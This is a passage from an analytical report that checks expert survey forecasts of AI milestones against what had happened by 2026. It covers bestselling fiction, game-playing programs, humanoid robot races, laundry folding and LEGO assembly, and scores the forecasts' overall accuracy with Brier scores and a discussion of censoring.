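In 2016, the aggregate forecast of 27 respondents was that AI would be able to write bestselling fiction in 33 years, or by 2049. In the separate 2019 survey, respondents gave an even chance by 2034. *Forecasting AI Progress* links this change to new language models, though it gives the 2016 forecast as 2059 instead of 2049. Between 2022 and 2023, the year in which ChatGPT appeared, the forecast for bestselling fiction moved earlier by more than the forecast for any of the other 31 repeated tasks in the chart by Grace and colleagues.

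Blind comparisons suggest that the change was justified, at least for short pieces. In August 2025 the fantasy writer Mark Lawrence published eight very short stories online, four by ChatGPT and four by established novelists. Nearly a thousand people voted on whether ChatGPT or a human had written each story, and overall they did no better than chance. Readers also gave ChatGPT's stories a higher average score.

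Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran a more careful test in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. Writers from leading graduate programs and several AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. Twenty-eight experts with the same kind of training and 131 ordinary readers judged the passages without knowing which were which.

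When the models were given only instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human passages. The odds ratio for writing quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and a lower number means a preference for the human passages. After the team fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passages, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style. The fine-tuning and writing cost a median of $81 per author.

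A novel is about 200 times as long as those 450-word passages. It needs a coherent plot, characters who develop and an ending that earlier chapters set up, none of which can be tested in such a short extract. The milestone also allows a short story, but the *New York Times* list ranks books, and single stories are rarely published as books.

The list is an even worse measure of quality than a music chart. Its editors compile it from a confidential sample of shops, and a large share of the places go to authors with an existing following. An unknown writer with an excellent novel usually fails to get on it, and so would an AI under its own name. A celebrity could probably get on it with a mediocre book written by AI. Publishers also have to consider that some readers would refuse to buy an AI's novel, however good it was.

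A better test would give readers complete novels without the authors' names, some by AI and some from the list, and ask which they would recommend to a friend. No such result exists for a whole AI novel, so the milestone has not been reached, even on the lenient reading. An AI novel that passed this test before the summer of 2029 would still be at least 20 years earlier than the 2016 respondents forecast.

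## Games and robots

Of the other thirteen milestones, nine are tasks in games or virtual worlds and four are physical tasks for robots. They include the four that respondents in 2016 expected soonest, and AI has clearly done only one of these. In early 2023, Levermore judged that AI had progressed more slowly than respondents expected in games and robotics, and faster in text and code.

| Task | 2016 aggregate (median) | 2022 median | 2023 aggregate | Nearest result | Verdict |
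|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning the World Series of Poker | 2020 (2019) | 2027 | by 2028 | Pluribus, July 2019 | Reached, about on time |
| Beating the best at Angry Birds | 2019 (2020) | 2024 | by 2028 | University teams' programs | Not reached, 7.5 years past due |
| StarCraft 2, from video of the screen | 2022 (2020) | 2025 | by 2028 | AlphaStar, October 2019 | Not reached, 4.5 years past due |
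| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2023 (2021) | 2027 | by 2028 | EfficientZero, 2021 | Not reached, nearly 4 years past due |
| All Atari games | 2025 (2026) | 2027 | by 2033 | Agent57, March 2020 | Disputed; 5 years early if it counts |
| A random new game in ten minutes | 2028 (2026) | 2032 | by 2033 | Claude models, 2026 | Not reached, not yet due |
| Go, with as little practice as a human | 2034 (2024–25) | 2032 | by 2033 | KataGo, 2019 | Not reached, not yet due |
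| Explaining a machine's moves | 2026 (2026) | 2031 | by 2033 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Disputed; 3.7 years early if it counts |
| Physical laws of a virtual world | 2031 (2026) | 2027 | 2035 | Language model agents, 2025 | Disputed; over 5 years early if they count |
| Folding laundry | 2022 (2021–22) | 2027 | by 2033 | Sunday's home robot, July 2026 | Not reached, nearly 5 years past due |
| Assembling any LEGO set | 2024 (2026) | 2027 | by 2033 | Robot arms with small models, 2025 | Not reached, 2 years past due |
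| 5 km race against the fastest runners | 2028 (2026) | 2032 | by 2033 | Lightning, April 2026 | Reached, nearly 2 years early |
| Wiring a new house | – | – | 2040 | None | Not reached, not yet due |

The medians are again Alexander's, and the 2023 limits come from the chart by Grace and colleagues. They give the waits for virtual worlds and house wiring in an earlier version of the paper. "Past due" means the time from the 2016 aggregate date to December 2026.

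### Poker, StarCraft 2 and Angry Birds

Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat professionals at six-player Texas hold'em over 10,000 hands. Its developers published the result in July 2019. The aggregate forecast was 3.6 years, or January 2020. Pluribus was half a year ahead of that, which is too little to count as early.

Every player in the match started each hand with the same number of chips, whereas in World Series of Poker tournaments the chips carry over and a player who runs out is eliminated. But the milestone only requires play "well enough to win", and luck matters so much in a tournament that amateurs have won the main event. A program that beats professionals over thousands of hands very likely qualifies.

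StarCraft 2 is a strategy game in which players build armies in real time on a map they can only partly see. In October 2019, DeepMind reported that its program AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players. It still fell short of the milestone because it could not beat the very best players half of the time, and because it received data about the units directly from the game, while the milestone allows only "a video of the screen".

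Levermore first counted the StarCraft milestone as reached, then reversed that judgment in the 2023 discussion under *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. One reason was that the champion Serral was playing under heavy restrictions when AlphaStar beat him in two out of three games.

Another participant replied that a lab could probably have closed both gaps. DeepMind had limited how fast AlphaStar could act because winning by speed alone is boring, but the survey's wording sets no such limit. Developers could also have trained an image model to turn the screen into the data that AlphaStar used. The task may well have been feasible by June 2022, the date of the aggregate forecast, although champions might have found weaknesses in a faster program too.

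In Angry Birds, players use a catapult to knock down towers of blocks. The milestone requires a program to play new levels better than the best human players. Respondents in 2016 expected this milestone before any other on the list, but it was the only one that had missed its 90% date when Alexander scored the survey in 2023.

The survey question refers to the Angry Birds competition at IJCAI, an AI conference. Mainly university teams enter the competition. In 2023 Alexander and Levermore both found that AI had not beaten the best human players, and since then nobody seems to have shown a program that can.

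Angry Birds looks well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, because each shot involves only a few choices and the game keeps score. The difficulty is in playing new levels. Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Phy-Q as a measure for physical reasoning intelligence*, built 15 kinds of physical puzzle in a version of the game. Programs that learned from practice could handle levels similar to those they had practiced, but they did not apply the underlying physical rules to new kinds of level. All of the programs scored far below people, though they were academic programs, and a leading lab could have used much more computing power.

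### Atari and Go with limited practice

Two milestones use games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 console that became a standard test for AI. In March 2020, DeepMind reported that its program Agent57 had scored above the human baseline on all 57 games in the usual test set. If that result meets the milestone for all Atari games, it came five years before the aggregate forecast of March 2025.

Alexander's list marks this task as not achieved, but it describes the task as beating "the best human Atari players". Under the survey's wording, the system only has to outperform professional game testers, and the human baseline for Agent57 also came from professional game testers. Agent57 also used the same general method for every game, so it needed no game-specific knowledge.

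The case for Agent57 is strong, and the milestone is disputed only because "all Atari games" can also mean the several hundred games that companies made for the console. The survey team seems to have meant the games that researchers normally use, because the survey's other Atari question mentions an earlier program that beat professional testers on 47% of games, a figure based on a test set of 49.

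Agent57 needed the equivalent of decades of continuous play to master the hardest game. The other Atari milestone allows only 20 minutes of training play, after which the program must beat human novices on half of the games.

EfficientZero, a program from 2021, came closest. It beat the human baseline on half of a set of 26 games, in a test that allows 400,000 frames of practice per game. The console shows 60 frames per second, so the practice time was

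400,000 / 60 ≈ 6,670 seconds, or 111 minutes

That is more than five times the 20-minute limit, and the 26 games leave out some of the hardest ones. But EfficientZero had to beat a practiced tester, while the milestone only requires beating a novice, so the remaining gap may be small. Nobody seems to have compared such a program with novices after 20 minutes.

The gap is much larger in Go, where the program is allowed only about 50,000 training games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in 2017 before beating the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. KataGo, a more efficient program, played about 4.2 million in its main training run in 2019. It probably surpassed the best human players before that run ended, but probably not within the first 50,000 games.

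The wording limits the number of games but not how long the program can study each one. A lab could therefore use far more computing power on each position, much as professionals analyze their games afterwards. It is unknown whether this would be enough. The aggregate forecast date is January 2034, but the milestone is more than two years late by the median.

### New games, explanations and physical laws

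Another milestone requires a system to play a randomly selected computer game about as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes of game time. The system may train on other games first.

General language models can now finish some long games. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 completed Pokémon Red in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps over several months, and that Claude Fable completed Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. The post argues that the fairest comparison is how much computation a child's brain and a model use to learn a game, and that Claude seems more efficient by this measure. But the milestone counts minutes of play, and models may have trained on the many Pokémon guides on the web.

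The post also describes agents playing the card game Slay the Spire 2, using software built for that game. They won six of ten runs on the lowest difficulty and none of 21 on a harder setting. Beginners usually lose their first runs, so these agents probably play better than a novice. However, this is only one game, and its turns have no time limit. A random selection of games would include fast action games, in which a model that needs several seconds to respond would do badly.

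This milestone is not late by either forecast date. The aggregate date is October 2028, and the median date of mid-2026 is too recent to count as late.

The milestone on explaining moves requires a system to explain a machine's choices in "any computer game that can be played well by a machine", in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman". Alexander credits ChatGPT with reaching this milestone in 2022. In the discussion with Levermore, he described a chess game in which ChatGPT explained its moves well until it began making impossible ones.

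Levermore then played Scrabble with ChatGPT and asked it to imagine watching Agent57 play an Atari game. Based on the answers, Levermore counted the milestone as reached. The answers are weak evidence, because ChatGPT never saw Agent57 play and made up both the moves and the reasons for them.

The word "feels" makes the task easier, since a layman may find a false explanation convincing. But the system is supposed to explain "the machine's choice of moves", which suggests that the explanation should be true. Finding the true explanation is still a research problem. Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted new ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, but this took a whole research project for one game. The milestone is therefore disputed. If plausible explanations are enough, ChatGPT reached it 3.7 years before the aggregate date of August 2026.

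The last of these tasks requires a system to spend time in a virtual world and then write down the differential equations that govern it. In the survey's example, the system experiments with a ball in a game engine and works out Newton's laws of motion.

Programs could do part of this long before 2016. In 2009, Schmidt and Lipson used one to find equations of motion from recordings of swinging pendulums. But people had set up the experiments and prepared the measurements, while the milestone requires the system to explore the world itself.

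*NewtonBench* (2025), a test for language model agents, comes closer. It changes known physical laws so that models cannot simply recall them, and lets the agents run simulated experiments. The best models often found the right formula in simple cases, but they did much worse when the system was more complicated or the measurements contained noise. The survey's example of a ball is simple and has no noise, so agents could probably already handle it, though they might fail in a richer virtual world.

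This milestone is disputed because its wording does not specify how complicated the world must be. If simple cases are enough, AI reached it more than five years ahead of the 2016 aggregate forecast, but about on time by the 2016 median. Respondents in 2023 were more pessimistic than either 2016 figure. Grace and colleagues give the 2023 aggregate forecast as 12 years, or 2035.

### The 5 km race

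In 2016, respondents expected robots to fold laundry first, then assemble LEGO sets, and later outrun the fastest people over 5 km. Robots reached the running milestone before the other two.

Humanoid robots improved very quickly once teams began to compete. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*, reports that only six of the 21 robots in a 2025 Beijing half marathon finished. According to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026), all six took more than two and a half hours, and human operators guided the robots throughout the race.

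On April 19, 2026, a robot from the phone maker Honor won the next race in 50 minutes 26 seconds, navigating by itself. (China Today calls the robot Flash, and other English reports call it Lightning.) The men's half-marathon world record was 57 minutes 20 seconds, which Jacob Kiplimo had set in Lisbon the month before, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning'* (2026).

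No robot seems to have raced the best runners over exactly 5 km, but the half marathon is good enough evidence. It is 21.1 km long, so at its average speed Lightning covered 5 km in

50.43 × 5 / 21.1 ≈ 11.95 minutes

or just under 12 minutes. For comparison, Berihu Aregawi ran 5 km on the road in 12 minutes 49 seconds in 2021, and Joshua Cheptegei ran 5,000 meters on the track in 12 minutes 35 seconds in 2020. A robot that can keep up a faster pace for four times the distance can very likely win the shorter race.

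The milestone came in April 2026, nearly two years ahead of the aggregate forecast of March 2028 and about six years ahead of the 2022 median. It was on time by the 2016 median.

Robots have since also beaten human records over shorter distances. In August 2026, Tien Kung Ultra ran 400 meters in 38.15 seconds, compared with the human record of 43.03, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026). The article also describes a robot that ran 100 meters in 9.39 seconds, then lost its balance and crashed just after the finish. Racing tests a narrow skill, and the milestone doesn't require a controlled stop.

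### Folding laundry

To reach the laundry milestone, a robot must match the median clothing store employee in both quality and speed.

Early research robots needed 10 to 20 minutes to fold a garment. In October 2022, nine months after the aggregate forecast date, researchers presented SpeedFolding, a two-armed system that took about two minutes. Its neural network learned from 4,300 actions how to smooth a crumpled garment by flinging, dragging and moving it (Michigan Public, 2022).

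Since then robots have become much more reliable, but hardly any faster. *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), from the start-up Sunday, reports that the company's home robot succeeded in 99.1% of 785 attempts to fold and stack garments. The clothes ranged from shorts to blouses, and the robot had not been trained in the test rooms. Its median time was 2 minutes 13 seconds. It was fastest with shorts, at 1 minute 14 seconds, and slowest with thin long-sleeved tops, at 2 minutes 44 seconds.

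The robot's times include picking the garment out of a pile and correcting mistakes, so a fair comparison should give the employee time for these too. Even if the employee takes 30 seconds for a T-shirt, the robot's median of 2 minutes 15 seconds is more than four times as long.

Sunday's scores may also overstate how well the robot folds. The robot averaged 4.72 out of 5 stars, but the company did the grading and deducted a star for crooked edges only if they were more than two inches out of line, so a shirt could get full marks and still look untidy.

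A French company has come closer to human speed on a simpler task. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that Gobano Robotics' machine folded white towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours with a 99.5% success rate. Its output was 68% of a human worker's, so in 18 hours it would do about as much as a person does in 12. That could be useful to a business, but the milestone compares speed, not endurance.

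Towels are also about the easiest thing to fold, since they are flat rectangles. No public system has matched a store employee's speed on mixed clothing, so the milestone is nearly five years past due. (Videos of home robots can give the opposite impression. As DeGeurin notes, a robot called Neo attempts chores while a person wearing a virtual reality headset controls it from elsewhere.)

### LEGO sets and house wiring

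To assemble any LEGO set, a robot has to follow printed instructions, handle very small parts and press them together without breaking what it has already built. The survey also rules out specialized hardware. In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University showed robot arms building small models from ordinary bricks, but the arms used a tool made for gripping bricks, and the models were far simpler than a large commercial set.

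Large sets are hard partly because small errors add up. Suppose that a robot places 99.5% of pieces correctly and cannot repair its mistakes. Its chance of completing a 1,000-piece set is

0.995^1000 ≈ 0.7%

Robots can sometimes notice and correct an error, so the real chance of success could be much higher. But a robot for this task needs either extremely reliable hands or a dependable way to take part of the model apart and try again.

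*Forecasting AI Progress* reports that respondents to the separate 2019 survey seemed more optimistic about LEGO sets than those in 2016. So far, little evidence supports their optimism. The milestone is two years past its aggregate forecast date of October 2024, although the 2016 median date was mid-2026.

House wiring appeared only in the 2023 survey, in which respondents expected it to take 17 years. The robot is given a one-sentence description and the information an electrician would have, and must then install all the electrical wiring in a new home without further help. It would have to drill through timber, pull cables through walls, work on ladders and make hundreds of connections, any of which could start a fire years later if made badly.

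Nobody seems to have shown a robot doing all the wiring in a house. Even the 99.5% success rate that DeGeurin reports for Gobano's towel-folding machine would be too low, because it would leave one bad connection in every 200. That machine also repeats one short task in one place, while wiring a house involves many different tasks in every room.

### Difficulty or neglect

Some of the late tasks may have been feasible for years, with no leading lab interested enough to attempt them.

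This explanation is most convincing for games. At the time of the 2016 survey, AlphaGo had just beaten Lee Sedol, and games were among the most prestigious tests of AI. A few years later, the largest labs had moved most of their attention to language models. The results closest to meeting the StarCraft, Go and Atari milestones all date from 2019 to 2021. Respondents were supposed to ignore which projects labs would choose, but they may still have assumed that work on games would continue.

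Levermore says the delay with Angry Birds is "mostly explained by no labs seriously trying it". When asked what labs could have done, Levermore considered four tasks: Angry Birds, the 20-minute Atari task, laundry and Go with limited practice. Levermore guessed that leading labs would have had a 40–50% chance of achieving two of them if they had tried a year earlier, but put little weight on this quick estimate. It still suggests that lack of effort was not the only problem.

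Some of these milestones are also difficult because they limit practice. AI has improved largely because developers gave it more data and computing power, which these milestones don't allow. A language model trained on Atari guides also breaks the rule against game-specific knowledge. Labs had little reason to work within such limits when they could easily give their systems more practice.

The Atari results suggest that the limits are not impossible to meet. The 2015 program in the survey's example practiced each game for about 38 days and beat testers on nearly half of its games. EfficientZero did about as well on a different set of games with less than two hours of practice on each, a roughly 500-fold reduction in six years. Reaching 20 minutes would require a further five- or sixfold reduction. Go would require a reduction of about 80-fold from KataGo's training run, so it is much less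 clear that a lab could meet that limit within a year.

Companies have tried for years to automate laundry, so neglect explains very little of the slow progress. 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by Business Insider, describes two failures. The Japanese company behind Laundroid, a $16,000 folding machine, filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and FoldiMate showed its machine at trade fairs but never delivered one. According to the article, a new group of start-ups has raised billions of dollars in total and made folding an early goal, but some of their robots still need minutes per garment and may fail with unfamiliar clothes.

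Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University writes in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that a running robot needs balance and power, but its route is predictable and the finish line stays the same shape. When a robot folding a T-shirt picks up one corner, the rest of the fabric moves, and a sleeve may be inside out or hidden. People can also feel cloth slipping, while many robots rely mainly on cameras.

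Robots also have far less data to learn from than language models do. Fung mentions Open X-Embodiment, a project that pooled more than a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot. That is tiny compared with the text on the web, and a movement that works for one robot may not work for another with different hands.

Sunday's results support the idea that a shortage of data was a major obstacle. The company trained its model on different amounts of data from people doing household tasks, then gave it the same final training each time. Without the household data, the robot folded successfully 96% of the time in familiar conditions but only 14% of the time in new ones. With about an eighth of the data, success in new conditions rose to 90%, and with all of it to 100%. Each figure comes from only 50 attempts, and the company ran the test itself, but the improvement is too large to be chance.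 The data made the robot reliable but did not solve the problem of speed.

Developers can also neglect a task because it is difficult. OpenAI taught a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube in 2019 and then closed its robotics team, partly because there was too little data to learn from. The start-ups that continued working on robotics had much less money than the leading AI labs, so more investment might have brought the laundry milestone forward. But for the task to count as feasible in 2022, that investment would have had to produce the missing data and a faster robot within a year, which seems unlikely.

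The race shows how quickly performance can improve when a task does attract attention. Between the two half marathons, the number of teams grew from about two dozen to more than 100, according to China Today, and the winning speed more than tripled. Better motors and training in simulation must have helped too, so the competition explains only part of the improvement. Angry Birds has not attracted similar attention, and until a leading lab makes a serious attempt at it, nobody will know whether the 2016 respondents were badly wrong about the task they expected AI to achieve first.

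## How accurate the forecasts were across the whole list

The tasks achieved furthest ahead of forecast are in mathematics, and most of the overdue tasks involve games or household robots. Examples from only one group could make the respondents look far too cautious or far too optimistic, so a fair judgment has to cover the forecasts for all 32 tasks.

In 2023, Levermore calculated an accuracy score for the 2016 survey, and Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 surveys with what had happened. Most of the forecast dates had not yet arrived. The 2016 survey's ten-year horizon ended in June 2026, so more of the forecasts can now be checked.

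### A score for the 2016 survey

Levermore (2023) judged which tasks AI had reached by February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. Because the survey allows a lab up to a year to build each system, Levermore compared the results with what respondents had expected within five and a half years. The comparison used the medians from the fixed-probabilities form.

By this count, AI had reached ten of the 32 milestones, and respondents had expected about nine. Many of the verdicts were judgment calls, so Levermore gave a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15 for the number reached.

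That "about nine" needed some estimating, because respondents had not given a probability for exactly five and a half years. Suppose that the median answers for a task were a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within ten. The chance within five and a half years must then be between 10% and 50%, and probably much closer to 10%. Levermore estimated these chances by eye, which put the tasks into six groups:

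| Estimated chance within 5.5 years | Tasks | Expected number reached |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 0.20 |
| 15% | 14 | 2.10 |
| 30% | 6 | 1.80 |
| 55% | 5 | 2.75 |
| 80% | 2 | 1.60 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.90 |
| Total | 32 | 9.35 |

The estimates were fairly accurate. The probabilities at five and a half years, linearly interpolated from the stated ones, add up to 9.2.

A forecaster can correctly predict how many milestones AI will reach and still be wrong about which ones. The Brier score tests for this by averaging the squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if AI reached the milestone and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

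For this score, Levermore used cruder probabilities, rounding each forecast down to the last level that respondents had given. The task in the example above counts as 10%. Tasks that had not yet reached 10% were rounded up to it. This leaves 24 tasks at 10%, seven at 50% and one at 90%, which add up to only 6.8 expected milestones instead of 9.35. AI had reached six of the 24 tasks at 10%, as well as the one at 90%, so the score is

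(6 × 0.9² + 18 × 0.1² + 7 × 0.5² + 1 × 0.1²) / 32 ≈ 0.21

Almost three quarters of the total error comes from the six tasks that AI reached although they counted as only 10% likely. The rounding hardly changes the respondents' score, which is 0.22 with straight-line probabilities, although Levermore thought it made the score unfairly worse. The straight-line probabilities improve the score on tasks that AI reached but worsen it on overdue ones such as Angry Birds, where the estimate rises from 50% to 80%.

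The first version of the analysis gave a score of 0.19. Levermore then changed two verdicts, marking the StarCraft milestone as not reached and the milestone for explaining a machine's moves as reached. The number of milestones reached stayed at ten, but the score rose to 0.21, so the score is sensitive to a few debatable verdicts.

### Would other dates have done better?

Levermore tested whether respondents had been too optimistic or too cautious by multiplying every waiting time by 1.5 and, separately, dividing it by 1.5.

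| Forecasts | Levermore, first version | Levermore, revised | Straight-line probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits 1.5 times longer | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| As given | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Waits 1.5 times shorter | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

(Levermore's summaries give slightly different figures from the detailed lists, which are the ones used here.)

The original forecasts did clearly better than the altered ones in both of Levermore's versions. Levermore concluded that people should trust the experts' remaining forecasts slightly more and put less weight on dates more than 1.5 times nearer or further away than the experts predicted.

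The last column weakens that conclusion. Many tasks had a 10% date of exactly five years, just inside the cutoff of five and a half. Slightly longer waits push these tasks below the 10% level, so rounding exaggerates the effect of the change. Without rounding, the longer waits score 0.23 and the original waits 0.22, a gap too small to mean much with 32 tasks.

A score of 0.25 is also easy to beat. Giving every task the same 28% chance, which adds up to nine expected milestones, would have scored 0.22. The respondents' separate forecasts for each task were therefore about as accurate as a single sensible probability applied to every task.

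Respondents did have some idea of which tasks would come first, though. Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random and got a score of 0.31, which is worse than the average of about 0.27 over all possible shuffles. The real forecasts beat both. AI had reached four of the eight milestones that respondents considered at least 50% likely, six of the 20 they put between 10% and 50%, and none of the four they put below 10%.

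### Early, late and not yet known

Alexander graded the 2016 medians in June 2023 and found six milestones that came earlier than forecast and six that came later, including overdue ones. Only Angry Birds had missed its 90% date. (By the dates in his table, seven or eight tasks were late, depending on whether half a year matters, but that is still close to balanced.)

For the 2022 survey, he counted nine early milestones and none that were late or on time. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early.

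These results are hard to compare because of censoring, the distortion that comes from leaving out events that have not happened yet. Suppose that ten forecasts all give an even chance of success within ten years. The forecasts are unbiased, and the tasks are in fact done after 3, 5, 7, 8, 9, 11, 12, 13, 15 and 17 years. What a grader finds depends on when the grader looks:

| Year of the check | Tasks done | Average lead of the tasks done | Tasks known to be late |
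|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 6 years | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.6 years | 0 |
| 17 | 10 | 0 years | 5 |

In year six, every finished task is ahead of its forecast, by six years on average. Anyone who graded only those tasks would wrongly conclude that the forecasters had been much too cautious. The same mistake would be just as likely in year ten, when half the tasks are done and none of the rest is late yet.

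In the 2016 survey, all six of Alexander's early milestones had a median forecast of 2026. Nine other tasks had the same median, and in 2023 nobody could know whether AI would reach those early or late. By June 2026, AI had clearly reached six of the 15 tasks, or 12 if every disputed case counts. If the forecasts were unbiased, we would expect seven or eight.

Censoring affects the 2022 result even more. The earliest median in that survey was 2024, so no task could have been late in June 2023, and finding that none was late provides no information. AI has since missed two of the 2022 medians, for Angry Birds in 2024 and StarCraft in 2025. Half of the 32 medians fall in 2027, so most of the forecasts have not yet come due.

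The early arrivals in 2022 are better evidence. In a well-calibrated set of 32 forecasts, only about three tasks should ever arrive before their 10% dates, and Alexander found eight within a year. But AI had already done three of his nine early tasks before the survey, and ChatGPT accounted for five others. The respondents clearly missed something important, but the early arrivals were closer to one large surprise than to eight separate ones.

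Alexander also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to achieve the tasks and the order in which it achieved them. That figure is rough because AI had achieved so few of the tasks.

### Forecasting things that had already happened

The three tasks that AI had already done are a different kind of error, because respondents didn't need to predict anything.

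| Task | Done, according to Alexander | 2016 median | 2022 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Grouping objects from unseen classes | 2021 | 2020–21 | 2025 |
| Python code for simple algorithms | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |

According to Alexander, the team kept them so that the 2022 survey would match the first one, and a few respondents did answer zero years.

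One possible explanation is that the question misled people. Anyone asked when AI will be able to do something may assume that it can't do it yet and look for a harder meaning. Alexander tested this with the five tasks he credited to ChatGPT. AI had not done these when the survey closed, so they were not trick questions, and the right answer was a few months. The median answers were four, five, five, nine and ten years, much like those for other hard tasks. So a misleading question can't be the main reason, although it may have made the answers for the three finished tasks worse.

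Respondents may also have read the tasks more strictly than Alexander's judges did. This explanation is most plausible for the Python task, where a strict reading of "given only" would rule out the code models of 2021. It is less plausible for poker, since a leading lab would hardly need five years to adapt Pluribus to tournament rules. The 2016 respondents also read the same wording and expected the poker task to take only three years.

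A third possibility is that respondents did not know what was happening outside their own specialties. Someone who worked on medical images might have had to predict when a program would play poker well. This could easily explain the poker answers, but it is less convincing for image grouping, since recognizing images was one of the central problems of machine learning. The surveys asked which area each person had worked in longest, so it should be possible to check whether specialists gave better answers about their own fields. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

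### The same number of years, whenever people are asked

Alexander's explanation is that many respondents gave whatever number of years sounded right, regardless of the date. If so, forecasts in the 2022 survey should be six years later than those in the 2016 survey. If people had a particular year in mind and learned nothing new, the forecasts should not change. The forecast for the median task moved three years later, halfway between the two predictions.

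When respondents give a similar wait in each survey, one group can look much more accurate than another. For the factoid questions, the median wait was almost the same in both surveys, at five years in 2016 and four and a half in 2022. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so by Alexander's dates the 2016 forecast was only a year off and the 2022 forecast was more than four years off.

Twelve of the 32 median dates moved at least five years later, which fits Alexander's idea well, but the waits did not stay the same across the list. Eight medians moved exactly one year later, from 2026 to 2027, because the typical answer for those tasks fell from ten years to five. The medians for theorems, the Putnam competition and bestselling fiction moved 14 to 29 years earlier. The most common median wait fell from ten years in 2016 to five in 2022, when 16 tasks shared it. Respondents seem to have chosen from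 a few round numbers, and to have chosen smaller ones by 2022.

A preference for round numbers and ignorance of other fields probably combined to affect the forecasts. A person who doesn't know that a poker program has beaten professionals still has to give an answer, and "five years" sounds reasonable. The published medians aren't enough to separate the two effects.

### How the dates moved between surveys

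The aggregate forecasts also moved later after 2016. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks and found that the newer surveys gave later dates for 15 and earlier dates for three. The 18 appear to be the tasks in the main chart of the 2016 paper. The team chose those tasks because a short label could describe them accurately. Alexander's medians for them split in the same way.

Researchers pushed most dates back despite six years of rapid progress, partly because nobody answering in 2022 could give a date before 2022. The aggregate dates for poker, Angry Birds, laundry and StarCraft had passed or were about to pass by the second survey, so they could only move later. Some of the other delays were reasonable too. Robots had made little progress with LEGO sets, for example, and a forecaster who noticed this should have moved that date later.

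The direction changed after ChatGPT. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the aggregate dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11, and the average change was one year earlier. More than a year had passed between the surveys, so the average predicted wait shrank by over two years. If respondents had always given the same number of years, the dates would have moved later, so at least some of them were reacting to events.

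For most individual tasks, the change was too small to distinguish from noise. Grace and colleagues tested the answers given in the fixed-probabilities form and found a statistically significant change at the 5% level for only seven of the 32 tasks, all toward earlier dates. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 32 tests, so the shift was real, but the average across tasks describes it better than any one task does.

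### What respondents expected by mid-2026

Grace and colleagues reported that respondents in 2016 expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years. Twenty is the number of milestones with at least an even chance, which differs from the number that should be reached. If 20 milestones each have a 60% chance, for instance, about 12 should be reached.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers to both forms of the question. Respondents who got the fixed-years form stated the chance that each task would be achieved within ten years, and these chances add up to 12.9 expected milestones. The answers to the fixed-probabilities form add up to about 18, if we again draw straight lines between the stated points. The average of the two totals is nearly 16.

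### What AI had done by mid-2026

The count of milestones reached is this report's own, based on the verdicts in the preceding sections, and no outside judge has checked it. The strict count includes only milestones marked as reached. The lenient count also includes disputed milestones whose strongest candidate had appeared by the end of June 2026.

| 2016 aggregate forecast | Tasks | Reached, strict | Reached, lenient |
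|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance or better by mid-2026 | 20 | 9 | 14 |
| Less than an even chance by mid-2026 | 12 | 3 | 7 |
| All | 32 | 12 | 21 |

The nine disputed milestones are:

- sorting long lists
- reading aloud like a voice actor
- telephone banking
- recognizing an object seen once
- a Top 40 song
- a new song in a named artist's style
- all Atari games
- explaining a machine's moves
- finding the physical laws of a virtual world

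Publishable theorems are missing because the strongest candidate came in October 2026. Allowing an extra year between feasibility and demonstration, as Levermore did, would raise the lenient total to 22.

The strict total of 12 is far below 20 but close to the 12.9 implied by the fixed-years answers. The lenient total of 21 is somewhat above the 18 implied by the other form. If about half of the disputed cases count, AI reached 16 or 17 milestones, very near the combined expectation. The 2016 respondents were not clearly too optimistic or too cautious about the number of tasks.

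The forecasts were much less accurate about which tasks AI would reach. AI had not reached six of the 20 tasks that respondents gave at least an even chance, on any interpretation of those tasks: StarCraft, Angry Birds, Atari after 20 minutes of practice, laundry, LEGO sets and translation learned from subtitled films. It had clearly reached three of the tasks that respondents expected later: the Putnam competition, the 5 km race and video from a new angle.

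The fixed-years answers allow a closer check because respondents stated the ten-year chances themselves, so no one has to estimate them. Levermore could not use these answers in 2023 because the first date they covered was still three years away.

| Median chance within ten years, stated in 2016 | Tasks | Implied number reached | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70–90% | 3 | 2.3 | 1 | 1 |
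| 50–65% | 13 | 6.9 | 7 | 11 |
| 20–40% | 12 | 3.5 | 3 | 8 |
| 1–10% | 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

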